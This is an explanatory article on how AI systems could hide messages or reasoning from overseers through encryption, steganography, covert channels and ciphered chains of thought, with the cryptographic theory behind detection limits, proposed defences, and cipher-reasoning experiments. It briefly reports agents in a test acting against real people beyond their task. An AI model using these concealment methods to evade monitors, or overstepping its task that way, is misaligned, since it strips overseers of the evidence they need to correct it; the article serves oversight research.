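# How AI systems could use encryption and hidden messages to escape human oversight

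## What overseers can read and how a message can be hidden

AI oversight means noticing when an AI system does something that its developers or users did not want. Much of this work consists of reading what the system writes. The leading AI systems run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce new text. These systems leave a long written record of reasoning, commands, messages and notes. If a system encrypted part of that record or hid a second message inside it, overseers would lose some of their evidence. Researchers have studied this possibility through mathematical theory and experiments, and in 2026 a few episodes with working agents made it less hypothetical.

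An overseer is a person, program or second model that watches for unwanted behaviour in an AI system. A monitor is an automated overseer, usually another model, that reads a system's output or actions and raises alarms. Agents write far more than people have time to read, so monitors do much of the reading.

### Agents and chains of thought

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code terminal, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. To fix a program, an agent might open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. At each step the model writes text, ordinary software runs any commands in it, and the software returns the result to the model as more text.

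The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests leading models before their release. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes agents that browse the internet, work with other agents and speed up AI research, sometimes in settings such as financial services or critical infrastructure. It defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

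A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers encourage it through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct final answers and so strengthens whatever reasoning tended to lead to them.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives a technical reason to take this text seriously as evidence. A typical language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes everything written so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back on the next pass. The chain of thought then works as scratch paper, and whatever is written there must be reduced from a large array of numbers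 to a token, usually one from a human language.

The argument applies only to problems hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning. On an easy problem, the model can settle the answer in a single pass and write a justification afterwards. Schulz borrows a distinction from Scott Emmons and colleagues between reasoning text the model uses to work out an answer and reasoning text that rationalises a result. In Schulz's reading of their work, current models report their steps faithfully in the first case, but overseers should not count on it in the second.

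Schulz uses this to sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. To address the danger that a model copies itself off its developer's servers, for example, the developer would have to show that the model cannot do this without a chain of thought, and that a monitor would detect it if the model used its chain of thought to plan the escape. The argument fails if the model can write its plan in a form that the monitor cannot interpret.

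### What overseers can examine

In May 2026 UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, a study of the evidence available to overseers and how that evidence might disappear. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, along with a literature review and the authors' own analysis. UK AISI's shorter account of the same work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things an overseer can examine: reasoning text, actions, messages between agents, and the model's internal activity. The full study also covers memory, which for present agents is mostly plain-text notes.

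Reasoning text is currently the most informative of these, according to Taylor's summary of the study. It can show what a model is about to do and why, which a list of commands often cannot. Overseers use it to detect reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, and evaluation gaming, where a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. It also helps persuade decision-makers that a problem is real. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring reasoning text, but acknowledged that any such monitor will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

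Actions are harder to fake than reasoning text. If an agent deletes a database, the data is gone whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor that works when a harmful act is plainly incriminating. It is less reliable for subtle flaws in code, because a mistake and deliberate sabotage can produce exactly the same line. The experts disagreed about how far developers could rely on monitoring actions if they added safeguards, such as blocking a suspicious step, undoing it, or making the model generate it again.

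Messages between agents show how a group divides its work and who asked for what. An action that looks odd in one agent's log may make sense, or look much worse, next to an instruction that another agent had just sent. Stored notes add context over time by showing what an agent carries from one session to the next. Overseers can read both today because agents write them in ordinary text. Taylor warns that this could change if developers move to memories stored as lists of numbers, or to models that keep adjusting their own weights between sessions (weights are the numerical settings a model learns in training).

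White-box inspection means examining a model's weights or internal activity instead of what it writes. Internal activity is a different kind of evidence from text because the model does not write it for anyone. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular pattern in the numbers passing through the model. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and presents probes that detect it in real time. A method like this could in principle keep working after a model's text had become unreadable. Some developers already run simple probes in production, but the more ambitious techniques remain experimental, and Taylor does not think they can yet make up for losses elsewhere.

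Overseers have a great deal of evidence to work with. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that logs, chains of thought and internal activity make an AI system's work easier to audit than the same work by a human. Developers can monitor an agent continuously, and have begun to explore doing so, whereas monitoring an employee this way would be impractical and socially unacceptable. UK AISI judges that existing oversight techniques largely work for existing systems. In a personal comment published with the summary, Taylor calls current oversight "not great, not terrible" and thinks that overseers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave.

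*Loss of Oversight* warns that oversight depends on features of present systems that nobody guaranteed. The study identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and grades the main ones by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. These figures are the authors' judgements, informed by interviews, and the experts disagreed on several basic points. UK AISI adds that nobody routinely tracks many of these features, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

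Later measurements point in the same direction. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked these features through UK AISI's tests of new models and found in December that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Better basic training and some design changes made models better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, could increase their control over its contents. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models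 grow more intelligent.

*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile kinds of evidence out of training. Penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning may only make the reasoning look better to the monitor. The paper also recommends that developers keep logs complete enough to reproduce an incident, and combine several kinds of monitoring that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

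### Three ways to keep a message from a reader

Encryption transforms a message so that only those who hold a secret value, called a key, can read it. The overseer of an encrypted exchange sees what looks like a string of random characters, but still knows that a message exists, roughly how long it is, when it was sent and, usually, which agent sent it and which received it. That is often enough to act on. For example, a developer could set a monitor to stop any agent that produces text the monitor cannot read.

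Steganography avoids raising this alarm by hiding the message inside innocent-looking text, called the cover text. The overseer can read every word of the cover text and still may not notice the hidden message. For example, two agents could have a real discussion about a software update while their choices between "quick" and "fast" carry a separate message to a reader who knows what to look for. Cryptographers have long studied whether any overseer could reliably detect such messages, and some of their results are discouraging.

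A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry messages, such as timing. For example, one program can vary how long it takes to finish a job, and a second program can measure the delays and decode a message from them. A monitor that only reads text would miss the message. To detect it, an overseer would have to think of measuring the delays, and then distinguish the signal from the ordinary variation in a busy computer's timing.

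Covert channels matter most to overseers who rely on containment, which means preventing an AI system from affecting or communicating with anything outside an approved environment. Containment is attractive because it does not require anyone to understand what the system writes, but it is hard to get right. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, after the institute gave them internet access to make the test realistic. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The agents in that case had an open connection, so they did not need a covert channel.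 Closing the open connections still leaves unintended ones, a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973.

A sender can also combine these techniques by encrypting a message and then hiding the result in a cover text, so that an overseer who finds the hidden part still cannot read it.

### A one-time pad on a single letter

The one-time pad is the simplest form of encryption and also the strongest. Computers store the letter H as the eight binary digits 01001000. To encrypt it, the sender needs a key of eight random digits, which could come from eight tosses of a coin. Say that the tosses give 10110110. The sender compares letter and key position by position, and writes 1 where the two digits differ and 0 where they match:

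```
letter H   01001000
key        10110110
result     11111110
```

The receiver, who has the same key, compares it with the result in the same way. Each digit flips back where the key has a 1 and stays the same where the key has a 0, which restores 01001000.

An overseer who intercepts 11111110 can't work out the original character by guessing the key. A computer can try all 256 possible keys in an instant, but each key produces a different character, so every possible character turns up exactly once.

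| Letter | Letter in binary | Key that would turn it into 11111110 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 01000001 | 10111111 |
| H | 01001000 | 10110110 |
| Z | 01011010 | 10100100 |

The coin tosses made every key equally likely, so the probability of seeing 11111110 is 1/256 whether the letter was A, H or Z. Seeing it therefore gives an overseer no reason to favour one row over another. An overseer who gave H a 3 percent chance before the interception should still give it 3 percent afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a message of any length, provided the key is as long as the message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved the system secure in 1949. His proof holds however much computing power the eavesdropper has, so a far more intelligent monitor would do no better than a simple one.

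The guarantee holds only if the key is random, stays secret, and is never used twice. Suppose the sender encrypts the letter I, which is 01001001, with the same key and gets 11111111. An overseer who compares this with the earlier result sees that the two differ only in the last digit, and can infer that the two letters do too. Comparing the results cancels out the key, and if the sender reuses it enough, the overseer can begin to recover the messages.

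Most everyday encryption uses shorter keys and offers a weaker guarantee. An eavesdropper could break it in theory, but the calculation would take far too long. The difference rarely matters for a monitor reading a log, because in both cases the monitor needs the key to read the message.

Overseers can read encrypted messages if they can find the key. If an agent creates a key with a logged command or saves one in its notes, the overseer can use that record to read everything the key protects. If two agents share a key outside any record, the overseer can tell only that they exchanged something. The overseer might then forbid unreadable messages or look for the content elsewhere. If a model composed the message before encrypting it, some trace of the content passed through the model's internal activity.

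Companies that sell access to AI models already encrypt chains of thought on a large scale, and they keep the key. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use the company's Claude models, explains that customers never receive the raw reasoning. They get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newer models, an empty field. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they return unchanged with the next request. Anthropic's server then decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier thoughts. One reason Anthropic gives for showing only summaries is to prevent misuse. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, says the encrypted field is also used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. OpenAI's *websocket events* page describes that company's encrypted reasoning as a way to continue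 a conversation when it stores no data from it. These measures hide the reasoning from outsiders but not from the developer, whose own systems produce the text and can decrypt the copy. Customers who want to oversee an agent themselves have to work from a summary and the agent's actions.

### Encoded reasoning

A model could also make its reasoning unreadable without using a key. Encoded reasoning is chain-of-thought reasoning that a monitor cannot understand. Schulz divides it into three forms and believes the list is complete.

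In linguistic drift, the model develops a new language or a new way of using an old one. A reader would recognize the characters, and perhaps even the words, but not understand the text. Schulz saw an early hint of this in OpenAI's model o3, whose chains of thought used ordinary words in such unusual ways that evaluators had trouble interpreting them. As with encryption, the overseer can see that the text is strange, but linguistic drift doesn't require a secret or any intent to conceal.

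A chain of thought that contains steganography reads like the reasoning anyone would expect for the task, but details such as the choice of synonyms encode the reasoning that actually produces the answer.

Schulz takes the idea of alien reasoning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In alien reasoning, the model works with concepts that no human has. Schulz compares the reader to a layperson faced with a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics. The individual words may be familiar, but no short translation exists. Since there is no code to break, an overseer would need to learn the concepts or find a trustworthy model that already had them.

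Different training pressures would favour different forms. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the right answer but not legibility, so the model's language can drift. Long chains of thought cost money, and a developer who penalises length may end up with a model that writes in a private shorthand. Many developers also penalise a model for straying too far from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. That should slow the drift, but Schulz notes that it could make steganography more likely, because a meaning hidden in conventional sentences incurs no penalty. A model trained against a monitor that flags certain topics may find new words for them. If the monitor also flags anything it cannot interpret, the model can pass only by making its text look ordinary. Alien concepts would probably appear only in very capable models, once human concepts had started to limit them.

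A model might also encode its reasoning on purpose because it has concluded that hiding its thoughts would benefit it. Schulz expects such a model to start with a new language, because steganography is harder. It requires text that carries the hidden reasoning and still makes sense as something else. When Schulz wrote in October 2025, nobody had shown a model encoding its reasoning to a significant degree unless researchers had instructed or trained it to.

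All three forms leave text that an overseer can store, study and perhaps one day decode, but a model can also reason without writing anything down. It may do the work inside a single pass through its layers, or a developer may build a model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. Schulz knew of two small demonstrations of that design in 2025, neither of which had scaled to the level of the best models, and the experts in UK AISI's study disagreed about whether it would become dominant. A better text monitor would not help with such a model. The overseer would have to rely on monitoring its actions, on white-box inspection, or on a second system that translates the internal numbers into language.

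## The prisoners' problem and the limits of detecting hidden messages

Since 1983 cryptographers have studied how well any overseer could detect steganography, and they have proved that under some conditions no overseer can do better than guessing. Their theorems apply to AI agents as well as to people because they don't depend on who writes the text. But the theorems rest on assumptions, and a developer who controls an agent's surroundings may be able to make some of those assumptions false.

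### Two prisoners and a warden

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, posed the problem as a story. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters, which the warden reads before passing them on. He allows the letters because he hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged letter. If he finds a code or a cipher, he will put both in solitary confinement. The prisoners need letters that look innocent to the warden but carry the plan.

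In the AI version, the prisoners are two agents, the warden is a monitor, and the letters are the agents' messages, shared notes or chains of thought. A single model can also be both prisoners, since it writes its reasoning at one step and reads it at the next.

Unlike Simmons's warden, a developer can rerun an agent from the same starting point, show its message to a different reader, or choose the random numbers that help determine its words. Most of the defences against hidden messages use one of these powers.

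### Hidden messages in digital signatures

Simmons came to the problem through arms control. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country might place instruments on another's territory. The owner would need to know that the host had not forged the readings, and the host would need to know that the instruments were sending only the agreed data. Designers therefore proposed letting the host decrypt and check each message.

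Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained why this check can fail. Suppose every reading has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same data. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the agreed data and is satisfied. The owner learns one extra bit (a single yes or no) from which form was sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Digital signatures leave room for much larger hidden messages. A digital signature is a number attached to a message to prove who sent it. Only someone with a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. In the two signature schemes that Simmons examined, the message took up a third of the transmitted data and protection against forgery took up another third. The remaining third came from a random choice by the signer, which the recipient did not need to check. Simmons showed that a signer who shared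 the secret key with an accomplice could use this spare capacity for a hidden message as long as the open one.

The signature would still be valid. According to Simmons, detecting the hidden message would be as hard for an outsider as breaking the signature scheme. The message is therefore only as well hidden as the scheme is secure, and J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes, the most practical example, within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work. The other scheme still supported the argument.

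The same principle applies whenever a sender can choose among several acceptable outputs, because the choice can carry information. A language model makes thousands of such choices in a long chain of thought.

### Cachin's measure of detectability

Simmons tied detection to the difficulty of breaking a particular scheme. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) offered a general measure of detectability that does not depend on the warden's computing power. He treated the warden's task as a statistical test to decide whether a text came from the source of innocent cover text, C, or the source of altered text, S.

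The measure is relative entropy, which expresses how different two probability distributions are:

```
D(C || S) = sum over all texts x of  P_C(x) × log2( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )
```

Here P_C(x) is the probability that the innocent source produces text x, and P_S(x) is the probability that the altered source produces it. If the innocent source is twice as likely as the altered source to produce a text, the logarithm is 1 bit. If both are equally likely to produce it, the logarithm is 0, and the warden learns nothing from the text. Relative entropy is the average of this logarithm over texts from the innocent source. A scheme is ε-secure if D(C || S) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is exactly 0.

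A short calculation turns ε into a limit on the warden. Suppose that the warden never raises a false alarm, so that he passes every innocent text. Let β be the probability that he also passes an altered one. His verdict is only a summary of the text, and summarising can't make two sources easier to tell apart. The relative entropy between his verdicts on innocent and altered text is therefore no larger than the relative entropy between the texts themselves. He passes innocent text with probability 1 and altered text with probability β, so for the verdicts it is 1 × log2(1/β). This gives:

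```
log2(1/β) ≤ D(C || S) ≤ ε,   and therefore   β ≥ 2^(−ε)
```

If ε is 1, for example, the warden misses at least half of the altered texts. Greater intelligence or computing power cannot lower this limit.

### One phrasing used slightly too often

Suppose that two agents exchange short status reports, and that each report contains one of two equivalent phrasings. Innocent reports use each phrasing half the time. Reports with a hidden message use them 60 percent and 40 percent of the time. For a single report:

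```
D = 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits
```

One report gives the warden almost no evidence. But if the reports are independent, their relative entropies add up. After 100 reports, the total is about 2.9 bits, so the warden's probability of missing the signal is at least 2^(−2.9), or about 0.13. After 1,000 reports, the total is about 29 bits, and this lower bound falls to about one in a billion.

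The floor is much lower than what a warden could achieve in practice. Any sequence of the two phrasings could occur by chance in innocent reports, so a warden who must never raise a false alarm can never raise any alarm. Real overseers accept some false alarms. If the warden accepts a false alarm rate of about 1 percent, the best test is to count how often the first phrasing appears and raise an alarm when the count is above 62 for 100 reports or 537 for 1,000.

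| Independent reports | Total relative entropy | Floor on misses, no false alarms | Misses by the best test, about 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 bits | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 29 bits | 0.000000001 | 0.00002 |

The warden misses the signal more than half the time with 100 reports but almost never with 1,000, so an overseer who keeps long records has a large advantage over one who judges each message as it arrives.

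A patient sender can regain some of this advantage. If altered reports use the two phrasings 51 and 49 percent of the time, each contributes only about 0.0003 bits. The floor is still about 0.82 after 1,000 reports, although the sender communicates much more slowly. The overseer also has to decide which messages to count together. A sender could spread the signal across many agents or users, and counting over the wrong group would dilute it.

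If the two distributions match exactly, D is 0 however many reports the warden reads. He will flag altered text exactly as often as innocent text, whatever test he uses.

### Wardens with limited computing power

Cachin's warden has unlimited time to calculate, but no real monitor does. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), limited the warden to a feasible amount of computation. In this version, text with a hidden message may differ from ordinary text, provided that no feasible calculation would reveal the difference.

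They defined secrecy through a game that favours the warden. He first studies as much innocent text as he likes. He then gets a sealed box that either hides messages in text or discards them and produces innocent text. He can submit many secret messages of his own choosing before he has to say which kind of box it is. His advantage is the difference between how often he says "hidden" for one kind of box and for the other. A scheme is secure if every feasible warden's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer.

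Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but nearly all everyday cryptography depends on them. If an overseer could always detect hidden messages, ordinary encryption would not work either.

The result assumes that innocent text varies enough that no possible next block has a probability of one half or more, whatever has been said so far. It also assumes a perfect way to sample innocent text, which Hopper and colleagues called the weakest point of all their constructions. The sender must be able to return to the same point in the conversation repeatedly and draw independent examples of what could plausibly come next. This may be impossible if the source of the text is a human being, because people remember what they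 have just written. Hopper and colleagues warned that a real warden would exploit any difference between the sender's samples and real innocent text.

### Why language models make exact matching possible

Earlier cryptographers could only assume the cover distribution, but for text from a language model it is available as a list of numbers. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can read the probabilities and return to the same point in the text as often as necessary.

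*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) states exactly when a hidden message is undetectable in Cachin's sense. Its theorem uses a coupling, which links two random quantities without changing how either behaves by itself. For example, two fair coins could be linked so that they always land the same way up. Someone who watches only one coin sees an ordinary fair coin, but someone who knows about the link can tell from it how the other landed.

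In steganography, a coupling links the secret message to the text. Encryption makes the message look like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key. The theorem states that a procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the message and innocent text. The most efficient of these procedures use a coupling with the smallest possible entropy, which leaves as little unused randomness as possible.

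The researchers tested their method on the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model, and it was up to 40 percent more efficient than earlier methods, according to the University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*. Finding the best coupling exactly is computationally intractable in general, so practical programs use approximations. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) extended these approximations to a much wider range of distributions and proved that their procedure always produces a true coupling. An imperfect approximation therefore reduces how much the sender can hide but does not make the message easier to detect.

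*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the 2022 method sometimes delivers wrong bits and needs too much computation to work comfortably with a language model's full vocabulary. For an overseer, it matters more that separate programs did the hiding, using a model's probabilities to choose the words. The tests establish that text from a language model can carry an undetectable message, but not that a model could write one unaided.

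### How much a text can hide

Even a perfect scheme can hide only a limited amount of information, which depends on the entropy of the text. Entropy measures how uncertain a reader is about what will come next. If a writer uses two phrasings equally often, each choice between them has 1 bit of entropy. If the writer prefers one of them 90 percent of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent it is 0.08 bits. If only one phrasing is possible, the entropy is zero and the writer can't hide anything in it.

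Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a scheme cannot deliver every hidden message correctly if the messages contain more information than the entropy of the texts that carry them, give or take a fraction of a bit. The proof shows that a scheme that exceeded this limit would also compress data further than Shannon proved possible.

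*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method whose number of hidden bits per cover text approaches the limit, the entropy of the source, as the texts get longer. The method works for sources whose next output depends only on a limited number of previous outputs, and the sender needs to know only that number.

This gives developers a rough way to calculate the risk. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, with an average entropy of half a bit per token, could hide at most 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for a short plan but not for a copy of the model. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports that the entropy of language models' output has been falling, which may help overseers, because a model that is more certain about each word has less room to hide a message.

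### What a sender needs, and how to take it away

The theorems describe what a sender could do with certain resources. An agent under a developer's control may lack some of them.

**The sender and receiver usually need a shared key that the warden does not have.** Without one, the warden could run the same decoding procedure as the receiver. A developer can search logs and notes for keys and limit what agents carry from one task to the next. But Hopper and colleagues pointed out that their approach also works with public-key encryption, in which the receiver publishes one key and keeps another private, so the two sides need no secret in common. A model that hides its reasoning from a monitor also has no need to exchange a key, because it is writing to itself. Whether separate agents could come to share a key without help has to be tested experimentally.

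**Control over the random choices.** Perfect security requires the sender to replace an ordinary random draw with one that depends on the message. A language model normally supplies only the probabilities for the next token, and software outside the model makes the draw with a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second computer can repeat the draw and check the result.

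Rinberg and colleagues built such a check to catch an attacker who has taken over the servers that run a model and is smuggling out its weights inside ordinary answers. A trusted log records every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server re-runs a random sample. Even without tampering, some tokens may not match, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can tip a near tie between two tokens. In their experiments, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2 percent of positions, so an attacker who wanted to avoid detection had little room to hide anything.

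The researchers tested the check on four open models with 500 prompts. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of tokens. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The guarantee assumes that the log and the checking server are trustworthy and that the attacker has no other channel, such as timing.

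A small leak can still matter at a large scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token can still leak after such a check. In the worst case, where a cluster of 200,000 processors runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every output, it could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. A single agent that wrote 10,000 tokens could leak about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. Keeping fuller records of the hardware, software and workload could reduce the leak further, since many systems already give identical results under identical conditions.

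Repeating the draw defends well against a tampered server but poorly against the model itself. If training has taught a model to prefer words that carry a hidden meaning, that preference is already part of its probabilities, so the second computer will reproduce the same words and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method gives no protection if the model itself has learned to reveal the weights. Always choosing the most probable token removes all randomness, but it fails for the same reason.

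The sender can match innocent text exactly only if it knows that text's exact probabilities. Any mistake in them leaves some relative entropy between each message and innocent text, and the total grows with the length of the record. An overseer with a better model of innocent text than the sender's can therefore expect to catch the sender eventually.

Cachin's result covers passive wardens, who read messages but do not change them. Postal censors in the Second World War went further and deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a hidden message. A monitor could likewise paraphrase each message before delivery. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive if the warden may make only limited changes. None survive if he may replace every letter with one he has written himself. The difficulty for a developer is to change each message enough to destroy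 any hidden content without losing the useful content.

### When nobody knows what innocent reasoning looks like

Overseers need the cover distribution as much as senders do. The warden in the status-report example knew that innocent reports were split 50/50. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model's chain of thought. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that getting one would be circular, because an overseer would have to know which reasoning contained hidden messages before collecting a sample of innocent reasoning. Samples from another model might not help, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

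One proposed method measures how much a text helps its reader. A hidden message is much more useful to a reader who can decode it. The overseer gives the same text to two models of similar ability: the suspected receiver and a trusted model called the sentinel. Each attempts a task with and without the text. The difference between their improvements is the steganographic gap. If the text helps the receiver far more than it helps the sentinel, it probably contains something that the sentinel can't read. A text can pass every statistical test and still produce a gap, so the method could in principle catch even perfectly secure steganography.

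In one experiment, the researchers trained models to keep track of a series of coin flips using code words. Reading the coded reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that had learned a smaller set of code words gained 37 points, so it missed about 29 percent of the benefit. A sentinel with no training in code words missed 92 percent. Letting untrained sentinels reason for longer reduced the gap, because they began to work out the code.

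In another test, a model had been trained to summarize loan applications in a tone that revealed the applicant's nationality without naming it. The measured gap was not positive, because any competent reader could pick up the same cues. The method therefore tests for private codes, and an overseer would need another way to notice bias conveyed through cues that anyone can read.

Anwar and colleagues name three conditions for using the method. The overseer must be able to intercept the text and replay it to both models, test their responses without real-world harm, and see the effect of the hidden content during the test. They argue that all three hold for a model's reasoning on a single question. Agents that work together for weeks are harder to test, because a hidden instruction might have no effect until much later. The overseer also has to guess what the message is for. If the test task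 is arithmetic and the hidden message concerns a password, the test may show no gap between the two models. A receiver that recognised the test could also ignore the hidden content and appear no better informed than the sentinel.

### What the Alignment Project wants theorists to prove

The existing theorems leave a large gap between what is possible in principle and what a trained model could do. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on AI alignment, has asked theorists to narrow it. Its agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, asks for both proofs that particular defences work and proofs that some kinds of detection are impossible, so that researchers can concentrate on approaches that could succeed.

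The entropy limit applies to any source of text. Part of the agenda is to find out whether theorists can set more specific bounds on how much natural language can conceal, and what limits a model would face in practice. Strong steganography usually requires long chains of calculation, much longer than a language model can complete in one pass through its layers. UK AISI considers it unclear whether a model could learn to do this internally, or whether ordinary training would ever reward it for learning. A proof that a model could not learn this would rule out the most worrying case, in which it produces perfectly hidden messages without an outside program. A model might still use cruder codes, or an agent might do the calculation in its code terminal, although the terminal's log might then reveal this.

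One of the project's questions is whether researchers can prove a limit on how much hidden information gets past existing defences, such as paraphrasing and monitoring. A separate group of problems concerns when overseers could detect or remove a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently only when it encounters a particular trigger.

Another question in the project is how to turn weak evidence of steganography into strong evidence. An overseer might occasionally get a model to translate its suspicious reasoning into plain language, but many of the translations could be false confessions. Collecting more translations would help if the errors were independent, as the reports were in the phrasing example. But a model with a general tendency to confess would make the same error every time, so a thousand confessions might be little stronger as evidence than one.

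## Tests of models reasoning in cipher

Even without perfect steganography, a model could keep its reasoning from a monitor by writing its chain of thought in a cipher, a rule for turning the letters or words of a text into something else. The monitor would see at once that the text was strange, but might not be able to read it. Experiments in 2025 tested whether models could do this and still reason well. The most capable models may not need a cipher, since measurements from 2026 show that they can solve fairly hard problems without writing any reasoning.

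### Why reading a cipher is easier than thinking in one

ROT-13 is one of the simplest ciphers. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "capital" becomes "pncvgny". It has no key, and applying it twice restores the original text. Internet users have long hidden film endings and punchlines this way, so language models' training data contains plenty of ROT-13.

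A model translating a ciphered sentence into English can use the whole sentence as context, so if it misreads one letter of "pncvgny", it can still infer "capital" from the surrounding words. A model reasoning in the cipher has no finished sentence to consult, so at each step it has to work out what follows from the previous step, encipher the result, and then read its own ciphered text as the basis for the next step.

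A rough calculation shows how quickly the extra burden adds up. Suppose that a problem takes 30 steps, that the model gets the reasoning right 99 percent of the time at each step, and that it enciphers a step legibly 98 percent of the time:

```
reasoning in English:   0.99^30            ≈ 0.74
reasoning in cipher:    (0.99 × 0.98)^30   ≈ 0.40
```

This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the whole argument fail. Neither is quite true, because models often notice and correct their own errors, and a misspelt word may do no harm. But a small error rate that would hardly matter in a translation can ruin a long argument.

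Writing in cipher also leaves a model less computation for reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to choose each token, and any layers it uses to convert a word into cipher are unavailable for deciding what the word should be. Ciphered text also takes up more tokens, because English words often have a token of their own, whereas a string like "pncvgny" usually breaks into several fragments. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) converted a large set of reasoning texts into ROT-13 and found that the texts took up more tokens.

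### Twenty-eight ciphers

Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) measured this handicap in *All Code, No Thought*. They tried to get up to 10 models to reason in each of 28 ciphers, through instructions and through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). They counted translated and compressed text as ciphers, as well as encryption. They measured reasoning ability by accuracy on maths problems, which have definite answers and usually take several steps.

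A model might solve few problems in a cipher simply because it doesn't know the cipher. To test for this, the researchers also had models translate ciphered text into English. Models could often translate accurately but still solved far fewer problems when they had to reason in the same cipher. So the difficulty was in reasoning in the cipher, as expected from the step-by-step argument.

The leading models of the time reasoned accurately in well-known ciphers such as ROT-13 but struggled with less familiar ones. Guo and colleagues found that models tended to perform better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns language. This is a correlation, and common ciphers may also be easier for other reasons. But accuracy improved only slowly as the researchers fine-tuned models on more ciphered examples, which fits the idea that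 models need a lot of practice.

Fang and Marks could not get four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), including DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT-13, a well-known cipher. The models failed to do so even for questions as simple as the capital of Hawaii, and even when the researchers explained the cipher letter by letter. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, could reason in ROT-13.

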